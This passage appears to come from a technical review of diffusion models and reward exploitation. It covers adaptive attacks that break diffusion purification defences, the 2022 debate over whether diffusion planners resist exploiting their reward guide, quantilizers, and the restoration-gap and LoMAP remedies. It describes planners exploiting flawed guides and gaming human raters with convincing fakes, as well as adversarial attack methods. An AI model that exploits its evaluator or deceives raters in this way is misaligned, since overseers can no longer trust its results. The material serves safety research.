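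On the other four fifths of the prompts, people who looked through up to three pictures from the original model found a correct one about as often as a single picture from the fine-tuned model was correct. Over all prompts, the fine-tuned model scored 9.3 percentage points higher on an automatic test than the original model's best picture out of 16, as chosen by a separate vision-language model. When people judged the pictures in two checks, the lead was 5.5 and 6.5 points. The automatic test may have exaggerated a real improvement because it relied partly on an object detector like the one in the reward.

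Image diffusion models resist exploitation better than unconstrained gradient ascent does, as long as the original distribution keeps enough weight. They lose much of that resistance when the guidance scale is very high or fine-tuning has no penalty.

### Removing an attack before classification

Researchers have also used diffusion models to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples. In 2022, Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture that an attacker may have altered, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. This is called *purification*.

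The added noise is meant to drown out the attack. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is 0.063 on the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models use. If 90% of the original picture's variance survives the noising, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the largest permitted change. The noise has to be strong enough to hide the attack without destroying the object that the classifier has to recognise.

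In theory, the purified picture x̂ follows this distribution, where x is the attacked picture:

p(x̂ | x) ∝ p(x̂) · exp(−a‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − a)))

The first factor is larger for natural pictures, and the second is larger for pictures close to the input. A diffusion model that has learned p perfectly is very unlikely to produce an unnatural picture that fools the classifier. But the diffusion model is a neural network with errors, and an attacker who knows the whole system can optimise the altered pixels against the denoiser and the classifier together. Researchers call this an *adaptive attack*.

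In early tests, DiffPure kept an accuracy of 71.29 per cent under attack on CIFAR-10. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) cut that figure to 44.53 per cent by using exact gradients and a better step size. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) identified two reasons why earlier tests had been too weak.

One problem was faulty gradients. The attacker needs to know how each pixel affects the final label after many denoising steps, but storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Earlier attackers therefore used approximations or recomputed the steps, and Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in every existing implementation of the recomputation. In some, rounding probably made the network run at slightly different noise levels on the forward and backward passes.

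The other reason was that most studies had tested the final attacked picture only once. Purification draws fresh noise every time, so the same picture may fool the classifier on one attempt but not the next. An attacker who can submit a picture repeatedly needs to succeed only once, so Kassis and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications led to a wrong label. For a stronger defence, they classified multiple purified copies of each picture and chose the label by majority vote.

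| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Early figure | 71.29 |
| Chen and colleagues | 44.53 |
| Kassis and colleagues, one purification | 48.05 |
| Kassis and colleagues, all of ten purifications must be correct | 17.19 |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote of ten | 39.45 |
| Kassis and colleagues, smooth attack, majority vote of 128 | 3.13 or less |

The rows differ in more than the attack, so small gaps between them mean little. The last row also limits how different the picture looks according to a model of human perception, rather than how much each colour value changes. Its attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise does not hide as easily as isolated changes. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to zero with all three classifiers tested.

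These tests used only 256 pictures per data set because purification takes so much computation. Mei, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, report that DiffPure needs 14.26 trillion operations per picture, against 1.12 billion for a common small classifier. A sample of 256 is too small to rank similar attacks but large enough to establish a fall from 71 to 17 per cent.

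Researchers disagree about which part of the system fails. Chen and colleagues observed that the attacks did not make the diffusion model output a picture of a different class. Some of the perturbation survived the cleaning, and they blame the classifier's sensitivity to what remained. Kassis and colleagues argue that the attack steers the diffusion model into producing adversarial pictures. Their proof shows that the attacker's gradient passes through the denoising process and can shape its output, but it doesn't measure how much of the failure is due to each network.

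Kassis and colleagues also tested MimicDiffusion, a defence that is more informative about generation because it starts from pure noise. It uses the attacked picture only as guidance, so no altered pixels enter the process directly. Its reported accuracy under attack was 92.67 per cent. When Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients through the guidance correctly, accuracy fell to 2.73 per cent if all 128 purified copies had to be classified correctly, and to 25.78 per cent with a majority vote. Starting from noise gave little protection because the attacker could still control the result through the guidance.

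All these figures measure whether a classifier placed after the diffusion model gives the right label, not how well the model generates pictures. In purification, the model only has to make a small repair to recover a real, unaltered picture, whereas a picture generated from noise has no original. The closest equivalent of purification for an agent is to denoise its observations before they reach a controller, which is a separate step from generating a plan.

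### Guarantees and diffusion classifiers

*Certified denoised smoothing* is a related defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, denoises each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Changing the picture slightly also shifts the distribution of noisy copies slightly, so the vote cannot change much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a true probability p of appearing on each copy, no change smaller than

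R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.84, R is about 0.5.

The guarantee comes from the added noise and the vote, and would hold with any denoiser. A good diffusion model makes the noisy copies easier to recognise, which raises p and therefore R. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues reported correct labels for 71 per cent of ImageNet test pictures, guaranteed against changes to the image up to a size of 0.5.

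That is a small radius. An attacker who changes every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 4 out of 255, the limit in the standard ImageNet test, makes a total change of about 6.1. Kassis and colleagues add that certification takes thousands of noisy copies per picture and does not cover changes that are larger than the radius but still invisible to people. Their attacks use the large range of alterations that the guarantee leaves out, so they do not break it.

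Chen and colleagues removed the separate classifier. Their *diffusion classifier* adds noise to a picture and has a diffusion model predict that noise once for each possible label. It then picks the label with the smallest prediction error, since the label "dog" should help the model denoise a picture of a dog.

Chen and colleagues calculated that a theoretically optimal diffusion model would reach 100 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. This model had the lowest possible error on both the training and test pictures, so the classifier could in effect compare each attacked picture with its original. The model they trained reached only 35.94 per cent. They raised this to 75.67 per cent by first adjusting each picture so that the diffusion model could denoise it more accurately.

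That last figure comes from their own evaluation, and the history of DiffPure is a reason to treat it carefully. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that rely on randomness or optimisation at test time, and Chen and colleagues' method uses both. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that RobustBench excludes these defences because adaptive attacks often break them.

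Diffusion models have held up better when used less directly, to help train a classifier. In *adversarial training*, a classifier learns from pictures that an attacker has altered, with the correct labels attached. Diffusion models can supply millions of extra training pictures. Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features. It reached 71.77 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with the usual limit of 8 out of 255 on changes to each pixel value. The diffusion model isn't needed after training, so random denoising can't distort the test results. When Huang and colleagues put a simple classifier directly on top of a diffusion model's features, without adversarial training, it resisted only small changes.

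### Adversarial training of the diffusion model itself

The defences above leave the diffusion model's own training unchanged. *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* (Briglia, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial training to the denoising network. The usual goal is to make a classifier *invariant*, so that a small alteration to the picture leaves the label the same, but the paper finds that a denoiser should be *equivariant*, so that its output shifts along with the alteration.

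In the earlier one-number example, the clean value is 0.5 and the noise value is 1.0. If an attacker pushes the noisy value from 1.0 to 1.06, an invariant network still predicts 1.0 for the noise, so its estimate of the clean value rises to (1.06 − 0.6 × 1.0) / 0.8 = 0.575. An equivariant network treats the push as extra noise and predicts 1.1, so its estimate stays at 0.5.

During training, Briglia and colleagues add a perturbation to the already noisy example and require the network's prediction to shift by the corresponding amount. They choose the perturbation at random or by searching for a harmful one. It is large when the example is mostly noise and shrinks as the content becomes clearer. Ordinary training teaches the network to remove one kind of random noise, and this method also teaches it to recover from other perturbations.

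Ordinary diffusion models struggled on three-dimensional toy data that included strong noise or scattered outliers. Training for invariance made the denoising diverge, while training for equivariance brought samples closer to the true data. Briglia and colleagues also report strong results on CIFAR-10 and on collections of faces and bedrooms, under heavy noise, corrupted training data and repeated adversarial attacks. As a side effect, the generated samples vary less. This is useful if the unusual training examples are mistakes, but it could also remove valid but rare examples.

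This kind of training addresses errors in the denoiser but not in the reward model. If the reward model gives high scores to the wrong pictures, a high guidance scale could still pull samples towards them.

### Properties without a counterpart in images

Resistance to compounding error has no direct counterpart in generating a single picture. An error in one denoising step can affect the next, but all the steps happen before the picture is finished. Nothing then executes the picture as an agent would execute a plan, so errors can't accumulate during execution.

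Resistance to distribution shift has no close counterpart in image generation either. Image models can receive prompts unlike those in their training. He and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a model on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model drew the right number 1 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model 38 per cent. But the prompt specified the new number, whereas a planner may receive no information about a wall that has been moved in a maze.

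## The argument that the advantage carries over to planning

### The 2022 exchange

The argument that diffusion planners inherit the image models' resistance to exploitation developed in an online discussion about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed what she saw as gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. She published the essay in August, and people debated it at length after it appeared on a discussion forum that October.

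One claim Grace challenged was that human values are fragile. On this view, values have many parts, and a machine that learned all but one of them would create a world people would hate. She replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, yet programs that generate faces don't leave out the nose. If a neural network can learn something as complicated as a face from examples, it might be able to learn human values too.

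Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, was unimpressed. He wanted to see whether the "maximally-facelike image" would look human. He thought a system that had learned what faces look like might still produce something inhuman when asked for the most face-like thing possible.

Participants understood that request in two ways. Some took "most face-like" to mean most typical. A face generator turns random numbers into a picture, so they suggested setting those numbers to zero, their most probable value. One participant did this with the generator StyleGAN2-ADA and got an ordinary face. Others took Soares to mean the picture that a face classifier scores highest, which is what a DeepDream-style search looks for. Grace's defenders agreed that such a search produces nonsense, but objected that nobody generates faces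 that way.

Soares's supporters answered that an agent with goals differs from a face generator. The most typical essay is of little use to someone who wants an excellent one. They need a way to recognise excellent essays that stays reliable even when a program searches for the highest-scoring essay.

Grace's sample faces came from a *generative adversarial network*, in which a generator is trained to produce pictures that a second network, itself trained to distinguish real pictures from generated ones, will classify as real. If the designer freezes the second network and keeps training the generator, the generator's pictures eventually exploit a defect in the second network. Diffusion models aren't trained against a second network, so one defender restated the argument for diffusion models and then for agents that plan by diffusion, but admitted not knowing whether anyone had built such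 an agent. Janner and colleagues had introduced one, Diffuser, earlier that year.

The argument has four premises:

1. A diffusion model draws samples from a distribution. It does not search for the input with the highest score.
2. A diffusion planner has the same structure as a guided image generator. The diffusion model keeps the trajectories realistic and the guide steers towards good ones.
3. Too much weight on the guide makes plans unrealistic, as it does pictures, and an unrealistic plan fails harmlessly.
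4. The dangerous case is a guide too weak for its diffusion model, which leads to a realistic plan for a terrible outcome. The equivalent for images is a convincing picture of a corpse when the user asked for a happy child. Training both networks together prevents this.

If this argument is right, designers can make both networks as powerful as they like without the failure Soares had in mind. Nobody in the discussion tested a planner, so the case depends on the reasoning.

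### Sampling as optimisation with a penalty

An unguided diffusion model only draws samples. A short derivation confirms critics' point that guidance changes this, because it pushes towards a high score while penalising departures from the original distribution.

Let q be any way of choosing plans, with q(τ) the probability of choosing the plan τ. The KL divergence from the diffusion model's distribution p is

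KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(τ) − log p(τ)]

where E_q is the average over plans drawn from q. Now suppose a designer wants a high predicted return J but also wants to stay close to p, and so tries to maximise

F(q) = α · E_q[J(τ)] − KL(q‖p)

The guided distribution is p̃(τ) = p(τ) · exp(α · J(τ)) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives α · J(τ) = log p̃(τ) − log p(τ) + log Z. Substituting this into F, the two log p terms cancel and leave

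F(q) = log Z − KL(q‖p̃)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. F is therefore highest when q = p̃. Each individual plan is a random draw, but the distribution it comes from is the exact solution to an optimisation problem, and α sets how much predicted return counts against the penalty. (Diffuser's shifted denoising steps only approximate p̃, so this describes its target.)

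An example with three plans shows how much the penalty helps. Plans A, B and C have probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001 under p, and the guide predicts returns of 1, 3 and 10. These predictions are correct for A and B, but C's real return is −100.

| α | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average predicted return | Average real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 1.20 | 1.19 |
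| 0.25 | 84% | 15% | 0.09% | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 23% | 0.8% | 1.53 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 4.58 | −31.8 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.08% | 99.9% | 9.99 | −99.9 |

The defenders were right that a guided sampler differs from a maximiser, which would choose C every time at any positive α. With α at 1, always choosing C gives F a value of 0.79, always choosing A gives 0.89, and the mixture in the table gives 1.90. But that mixture makes C about 3,300 times as likely as it is under p. Strengthening the guidance from α = 0.25 upwards is exploitation, because it raises the predicted return and lowers the real one.

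One reply was that the guidance scale is only a setting, so turning it too high is like deliberately breaking a good system. At a scale of 0.25, the planner in the example does slightly better than the data. But it is hard to know where to stop, because the predicted return keeps rising past the best setting. Test runs may not reveal the problem either. At a scale of 0.5, C is already common enough to cancel the benefit of guidance, yet a set of a hundred test runs would miss it almost half the time.

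### When an error outweighs rarity

The guided planner prefers C to A when

p(C) · exp(α · J(C)) > p(A) · exp(α · J(A))

To see what part the guide's error plays, write R for the real return and let e be the amount by which the guide overrates C, so that J(C) = R(C) + e. If the guide is right about A, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

e > R(A) − R(C) + (1/α) · log(p(A) / p(C))

C overtakes A only when the guide's error exceeds the real difference in their returns plus a term for how much rarer C is. In the example, the guide overrates C by 110, which is 9 more than the real difference of 101. The logarithm of 0.9/0.0001 is about 9.1, so C overtakes A once α exceeds 9.1/9, or about 1.01.

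Rarity gives weak protection because the threshold depends only on its logarithm, divided by α. If C were ten times rarer, the threshold would rise only to 1.27. To keep C less likely than A at a scale of 2, the diffusion model would have to give C a probability below about one in 73 million. A model trained on a few million steps of recorded movement has little basis for estimating probabilities that small.

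A flawed guide can still improve real returns. Suppose that under p the real returns are normally distributed with variance 4, and the guide's errors are independent of them and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Guidance then raises the average real return by 4α and the average error by α. When α is 1, the predicted improvement is 5 and the real improvement is 4. Stronger guidance always raises the average real return in this example, but by less than the guide predicts.

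Whether guidance is safe therefore depends on how the guide's errors are distributed as well as their average size. Small errors spread evenly over all plans make the chosen plan turn out worse than predicted, but a large error on a rare plan, such as one that goes through a nonexistent gap in a wall, can determine which plans the planner chooses.

### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how far a planner can move away from p. It ranks plans by predicted return and keeps the top plans that together hold a chosen fraction of the probability under p. It then draws one of them at random, in proportion to their probabilities under p.

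With the fraction set to a tenth, the quantilizer in the example keeps B and C, whose probabilities add up to 0.1. It chooses C once in a thousand times, and its average real return is 2.90, more than twice the best figure in the table. The exact size of C's score makes no difference to the quantilizer. If the guide predicted 1,000 for C instead of 10, the quantilizer would still choose C once in a thousand times, while a guided planner would choose it practically every time, even at a scale of 0.5. At this fraction, no plan can become more than ten times as likely as it is under p.

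Generate-and-select planners have a similar limit. With ten candidates, the chance of choosing any given plan is at most ten times its original probability. In the example, the planner chooses C 0.1 per cent of the time, and its average real return is 2.20. This may partly explain why selection beat guidance in most of Lu and colleagues' tests, though errors in approximate guidance could also be a cause.

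One critic in the 2022 discussion pointed out that these limits cap the risk only relative to p, so they help little if p already contains dangerous plans. If one recorded plan in a hundred is disastrous and the guide rates those plans highest, a quantilizer that keeps the top hundredth chooses a disaster every time. The critic's example was a plan to build a powerful optimiser to do the job. People might well try this, so a distribution learned from human plans would include it, and a guide would probably rate it highly.

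### Typical plans and unusual ones

Critics argued that even if the penalty works, it works by giving up quality for typicality. This does little harm when the goal is a face, because faces are common in collections of photographs. One critic predicted that the method would fail for a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except those with faces. A classifier could push the model towards faces, but the results would be nightmarish or need a lot of fiddling.

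The guidance formula supports the general point. It uses only p and J, so it gives the same probability to a disastrous plan and an excellent one if they are equally rare and have the same predicted return. If C's true return were 10, the probabilities in the table would be the same. A scale low enough to keep out the disastrous plan would also keep out the excellent one. A plan with zero probability under p stays at zero however high its predicted return.

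This matters less in Maze2D, where a planner can find good routes by combining familiar segments, without going far from its data. Critics had more ambitious systems in mind. An agent that only generates plans people might make could be faster and cheaper than a person, but it would repeat human mistakes and miss good plans that nobody would think of.

The defenders replied that the training trajectories do not have to come from people. A designer could generate them with a learned dynamics model and keep retraining the planner on its own plans. The training data would then gradually include more unusual plans.

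Retraining in this way also weakens the penalty. Suppose each round trains a new diffusion model on plans from the last guided planner, then guides it with the same guide and scale. The exponentials multiply, so by round k the planner is sampling from

p(τ) · exp(kα · J(τ))

up to a constant. With α at 0.5, the share of plan C is 0.8 per cent in the first round, 33 per cent in the second and 99.9 per cent in the fourth. The designer never touches the guidance scale, but the effect is the same as quadrupling it. One defender acknowledged that retraining would bias plans towards the guide's targets and expected designers to be able to adjust for it. The obvious adjustment is to run the new plans in the real world, or in an accurate simulator, and correct the guide's scores between rounds.

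Another participant questioned whether a serious planner would rely on diffusion at all, since tree search is much better at finding the few action sequences that lead to an unusually good result. The same participant added that tree search also searches so hard that it finds errors in most learned dynamics models. A defender answered that tree search would not scale as well as planning done entirely by a neural network, but neither participant offered measurements.

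Later work makes the objection harder to dismiss. Tree search improved Diffuser's results in mazes, which gives designers a reason to combine the two. The maze experiments did not test whether the combination exploits its guide, but adding search removes any safety that came from searching less hard.

### Judging an image and executing a plan

The premise that unrealistic plans fail harmlessly comes from experience with images. When an image generator draws a face with three eyes, someone sees the mistake and deletes the picture, but an agent usually acts on its plan without anyone checking it first.

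Under receding-horizon control, the agent executes the first action before anything has tested the rest of the plan. If a plan goes through a wall at step 40, the first 39 steps may be entirely feasible, but they take the agent towards the wall. In a maze this wastes time. If a car's plan goes through a parked lorry, the first action may be to accelerate towards it.

Replanning lets the agent change course only if the next plan is different. A guide that overrates the route through the lorry will probably still overrate it from a metre closer. Replanning does help with faults in the distant part of a plan, because the agent discards that part and may never reach the fault.

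A plan that an agent follows without replanning has less room for error than a picture. A picture with one wrong pixel in a thousand still looks fine. But if each step in a 384-step plan has a 99.9 per cent chance of being feasible, independently of the others, the whole plan has only a 68 per cent chance of being feasible.

A more basic problem is that an overrated plan can be feasible. Plan C could be a path through a wall, or it could be a feasible sequence of actions whose consequences the guide gets wrong. Guidance makes both more likely for the same reason. A better diffusion model assigns less probability to impossible plans, which removes the harmless failures but leaves the feasible, harmful ones. The defenders accepted that realistic plans for bad outcomes are the dangerous case, but they attributed it to a weak guide and treated exploitation as a separate, harmless problem. The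 three-plan example shows that exploitation can also produce the dangerous case.

It is also easier to judge a picture than a plan. Two people who discussed Grace's essay agreed that this was an important weakness in the comparison with faces. People can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly, because it only has to look like a face. The success of a plan depends on what happens in the world, and an observer sees only part of that. For example, if the plan is meant to keep a diamond safe in a room, a thief may swap the diamond for a copy that looks the same on camera.

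They also discussed rare failures. A face generator that fails once in a million attempts is excellent, since a bad picture does almost no harm and provides an example for further training. A planner that replans ten times a second makes a million plans in about 28 hours. If a single bad plan can cause a fatal accident, good average performance is weak evidence that the system is safe.

The defenders proposed checking plans before executing them. An agent can generate and evaluate far more plans than it executes, and designers can test a whole system in an isolated simulation before it acts in the world. How much a check helps depends on how strongly the guide favours bad plans. Suppose C stands for a family of similar plans, and a check rejects 99 per cent of them while accepting every A and B. At a guidance scale of 1, 0.5 per cent of the plans that pass are Cs. At a scale of 2, 91 per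 cent are Cs, because hardly any of the generated plans are As or Bs.

### Training the guide and the diffusion model together

The defenders relied on a guide that improves along with the diffusion model to prevent realistic plans for terrible outcomes. They found the history of image models encouraging because neural networks outperformed people at recognising pictures, at least on some tests, years before they could generate realistic ones. If judging is easier than generating for plans too, a designer should be able to build a good enough guide in time.

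The critics answered that recognising typical examples is much easier than withstanding a search for errors, as adversarial examples show for image classifiers. A guide may likewise rank recorded trajectories almost perfectly but badly misjudge a plan that only a guided planner would generate.

Joint training could close that gap if it included such plans. Under p, plan C turns up once in 10,000 samples, so a data set of 10,000 trajectories has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it, but a guided planner with a scale of 1 generates C a third of the time. A designer who runs those plans in a simulator, records the real returns and retrains the guide would find and correct the error within a few attempts. Adversarial training improves image classifiers in much the same way. The planner might then generate another overrated plan, so the designer would have to repeat these steps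 until the remaining errors were too small or too rare to matter.

This works when trials are cheap and the real return is easy to measure. In a simulated maze, the point either reaches the goal or does not. For the broad goals that Grace and Soares had in mind, the scores would have to come from people, who make mistakes that a planner can exploit. One critic expected bad results even if many perfectly diligent human judges replaced the guide. A planner could get high ratings by making an outcome look good, like the false villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. More training on those ratings would teach the guide to give high scores to convincing fakes. The defenders thought isolated simulations would expose such deception, but someone would still have to recognise it there.

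Most experiments on diffusion planners use offline reinforcement learning, where the designer cannot correct the guide this way because they cannot run new trials to find its mistakes before the agent acts on them.

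## Whether plans stay feasible when steered towards high reward

A designer can look for problems in the plans themselves without running new trials. In a maze, a path through a wall is easy to recognise on a map, so much of the research on infeasible plans counts these artifact plans. The count is only indirect evidence of exploitation, because Diffuser uses no return predictor in Maze2D and some of its plans still cross walls. Those crossings must come from the diffusion model or from inpainting, which fixes both ends of the plan. Testing resistance to exploitation also requires a learned guide that the planner could exploit.

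### The restoration gap

Lee and colleagues wanted to recognise bad plans without a map. Their measure, the *restoration gap*, uses the same diffusion model that generated the plan. It adds heavy noise to the finished plan, removes the noise with the model, and measures the distance between the result and the original:

gap(τ) = E ‖τ − restore(τ + σε)‖

Here σ is the noise level, and E averages over random draws of the noise ε (ten draws in Maze2D). The model should rebuild something close to a valid route, because the route is made of familiar segments, but it will probably reroute a path through a wall, which has an unfamiliar segment.

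In Maze2D-Large, plans that crossed walls had larger restoration gaps than feasible plans. The gap separated the two groups better than two scores from image generation, which compare a sample with its nearest neighbours in the training data. It also did better than a discriminator, a network that learns to tell recorded trajectories from generated ones. Lee and colleagues found that the discriminator focused on individual steps and missed faults in the overall route.

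They also prove that a threshold on the gap can keep both false alarms and missed artifacts rare. However, the proof assumes that the score, the gradient of the log density, is longer for every artifact plan than for any normal plan, by a stated margin. For a 384-step maze plan and error rates of at most 10 per cent, that margin is about 196/σ, roughly four times the length of an ordinary noisy sample's score (about 48/σ). The proof doesn't establish that wall-crossing plans satisfy this assumption. The measured separation is better evidence, though it comes from one maze.

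A large gap means a plan is unusual under the diffusion model, which is not the same as being infeasible. The model might reroute a valid shortcut that appears in few recordings. It might also leave a path through a wall unchanged if it has wrongly learned that the wall is open there. The gap may also be small for a feasible plan whose consequences the guide overrates.

### A corrective guide that needed correcting

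Lee and colleagues also used the gap to improve plans during denoising. Computing it for every partly denoised plan would take too long, so they trained a network, the gap predictor, on 500,000 generated plans. The network's gradient steers denoising towards plans with a small predicted gap, in addition to the guidance from a return predictor if there is one.

The gap predictor is another learned function that the planner can exploit. A small change to a plan may lower the predicted gap without making the plan more feasible. Lee and colleagues expected this and added a regulariser, a penalty meant to discourage these false corrections. It uses an attribution map, which estimates how much each step of the plan contributes to the predicted gap. The penalty is larger when these contributions vary sharply from step to step. They reasoned that a bad plan usually has a faulty sequence of steps,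 so a prediction that depends on one step alone is suspicious.

| Task | Diffuser | With gap predictor | With predictor and regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Large | 123.5 | 135.4 | 143.9 |
| Maze2D-Large, random goals | 141.2 | 148.3 | 150.9 |
| Locomotion, average | 75.3 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| Block stacking, average | 48.8 | 58.2 | 61.0 |

In another test on Maze2D-Large, Lee and colleagues raised the number of plans available to the planner from one to nine. Without the regulariser, performance fell as the number rose, which they attribute to adversarial plans. Every regulariser strength they tried did better than none. More search against the learned guide made the real results worse, so the planner was exploiting it, although this guide predicted restoration gaps instead of returns.

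The regulariser reduced the problem in these tests but cannot rule it out, because it penalises only one pattern that false corrections might follow, and a planner could find errors that follow another.

### Why even a well-trained guide pushes wrongly

Lee and Choi examined the return predictor itself, which has the same flaw as the approximate guidance in the earlier image example. For a half-denoised plan τᵢ that will become a finished plan τ₀, exact guidance at a scale of 1 follows the gradient of

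log E[exp(J(τ₀)) | τᵢ]

but even a perfectly trained guide predicts only

E[J(τ₀) | τᵢ]

Lee and Choi call the distance between the gradients of these two quantities the *guidance gap*.

The trained guide can push too weakly or too hard, as a plan with two possible outcomes shows. Suppose a half-denoised plan will become a route with a return of 10 with probability p, and otherwise a route with a return of 0. The trained guide predicts 10p, so its slope with respect to p is always 10. The exact quantity is log(1 − p + p · e¹⁰), whose slope is about 100 when p is 0.01 and about 2 when p is 0.5. The trained guide therefore pushes ten times too weakly when p is 0.01 and five times too hard when the two routes are equally likely. More training data would not remove this error, because the guide already matches its training target exactly.

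Lee and Choi argue that the gap grows with the number of values in a plan, d. Their bound is

guidance gap ≥ c · √d / √(1 − aᵢ)

for some constant c that does not depend on d. It supports their claim that long plans with many state variables are especially likely to leave the data manifold. But the statement only says that some noised trajectory τᵢ has a gap this large. It gives no lower bound for typical noised trajectories, or for those that a planner visits while denoising.

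The proof also has a weakness. It writes the difference between the gradients as −E[δ · ε] / √(1 − aᵢ), where ε is the noise and

δ = exp(J) / E[exp(J)] − J

Lee and Choi point out that ε has a length of about √d and choose a τᵢ for which δ and ε are well aligned. However, long noise vectors don't imply that the average E[δ · ε] is long. Under the Gaussian assumption in the proof, the noise has a variance of 1 in any single direction, regardless of the number of dimensions, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the length of E[δ · ε] is at most √E[δ²].

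If returns lie between 0 and 1, neither the size of δ nor that length can exceed about 2.7. For a maze plan with 2,304 numbers, √d is 48, and it keeps growing for longer plans while the limit stays at 2.7, so no fixed c can satisfy the bound for every d. The gap may still grow in practice, since longer plans often have more widely varying returns, but the number of dimensions alone does not make it grow. The proof's Gaussian assumption also treats all clean plans as equally likely before the noise is added, so it omits the data manifold that guidance supposedly pushes plans away from.

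The two formulas differ whether or not the √d bound holds. Experiments are needed to determine how far this mismatch pushes ordinary plans off the manifold.

### Projecting plans back towards the data

Lee and Choi's remedy is LoMAP, short for Local Manifold Approximation and Projection. It needs no further training, but the planner must have access to the recorded trajectories while it plans. After each guided denoising step, LoMAP does the following:

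1. Estimate the clean plan from the current noisy one, using the diffusion model's noise prediction.
2. Find the recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate.
3. Add noise to these trajectories until they match the current noise level.
4. Use principal component analysis to find the few directions that account for 99 per cent of the variation among them.
5. Remove any part of the noisy plan that lies outside those directions.

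The last step multiplies the plan τ by a matrix, τ ← UUᵀτ, where the columns of U are the directions that LoMAP keeps. Suppose each plan has only two numbers, the neighbours all lie along the direction (0.8, 0.6), and guidance has moved the plan to (1.0, 0.5). LoMAP moves it to (0.88, 0.66), the nearest point on that line, so guidance can only shift the plan along the line.

A straight line or flat subspace approximates the feasible plans only roughly and locally. For example, two recorded routes may pass a wall on opposite sides, and a blend of them would go through it. Choosing close neighbours makes this less likely. Lee and Choi also acknowledge that their similarity measure may work poorly for very high-dimensional data such as camera images, and that staying close to the recordings may rule out new behaviour. The method also leaves a plan unchanged if it resembles the recordings, even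 when its predicted reward is too high.

To test whether LoMAP prevents wall crossings, Lee and Choi chose random start and goal positions in Maze2D-Large and generated 10, 20 or 30 plans for each pair. They counted a pair as failed if any of its plans crossed a wall.

| Plans per pair | Diffuser | Diffuser with wall penalty | Diffuser with LoMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
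| 30 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

Diffuser's 0.66 is the share of pairs for which at least one of 30 plans crossed a wall, not the share of all plans that did. If every plan were equally likely to fail, the 0.50 for ten plans would imply a failure rate of only 6.7 per cent per plan. At that rate, 88 per cent of pairs would fail with 30 plans, but only 66 per cent did, so the crossings must be concentrated in certain pairs. LoMAP's figure hardly rises with more plans, which suggests that LoMAP removes most of the occasional crossings but still fails on a group of difficult pairs.

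Execution results improved too.

| Task | Planner | Without LoMAP | With LoMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Large | Diffuser | 123.0 | 151.9 |
| Locomotion, average | Diffuser | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| AntMaze, average | Diffuser | 13.3 | 34.2 |
| AntMaze, average | Hierarchical Diffuser | 55.3 | 86.7 |

The locomotion tasks are the most relevant to exploitation because Diffuser uses its return predictor there. Lee and Choi compared each planned next state with the state the true simulator reached from the same state and action. LoMAP reduced the mean squared error on all nine data sets, by 8 to 39 per cent. The comparison did not include an unguided planner, so it is unclear how much of the original error came from the guide.

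The size of the improvements depends on the baselines. On one data set for the one-legged hopping robot, Diffuser scores 74.3 in Lee and Choi's table and 58.5 in the table by Lee and colleagues, so the gap predictor's score of 82.5 is 8 points above one baseline and 24 above the other. Lee and Choi also compare LoMAP with the unregularised gap predictor, which scored 135.4 in Maze2D-Large. LoMAP leads that version by 16 points, but it leads the regularised version, which scored 143.9, by 8.

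The hierarchical result needs even more caution. Lu and colleagues' survey of published scores lists the same planner, without LoMAP, at 83.6 and 88.7 on two AntMaze tasks. Both scores are higher than any of the four that Lee and Choi averaged to get their baseline of 55.3. Differences between versions of the task or code could explain this, but LoMAP may add far less than 31 points to a well-tuned hierarchical planner.

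### Steering a plan or choosing one

Generate-and-select planners avoid the guidance gap because they score only finished plans. Lu and colleagues compared both forms of guidance with selection from a default of 50 plans. The table gives results for classifier-free guidance, which uses a requested return instead of a separate guide. Each entry uses the spacing between planned states that gave the best average.

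| Tasks | Classifier-free guidance | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 88.6 | 83.8 |
| AntMaze | 57.1 | 83.2 |
| Maze2D | 93.5 | 163.6 |

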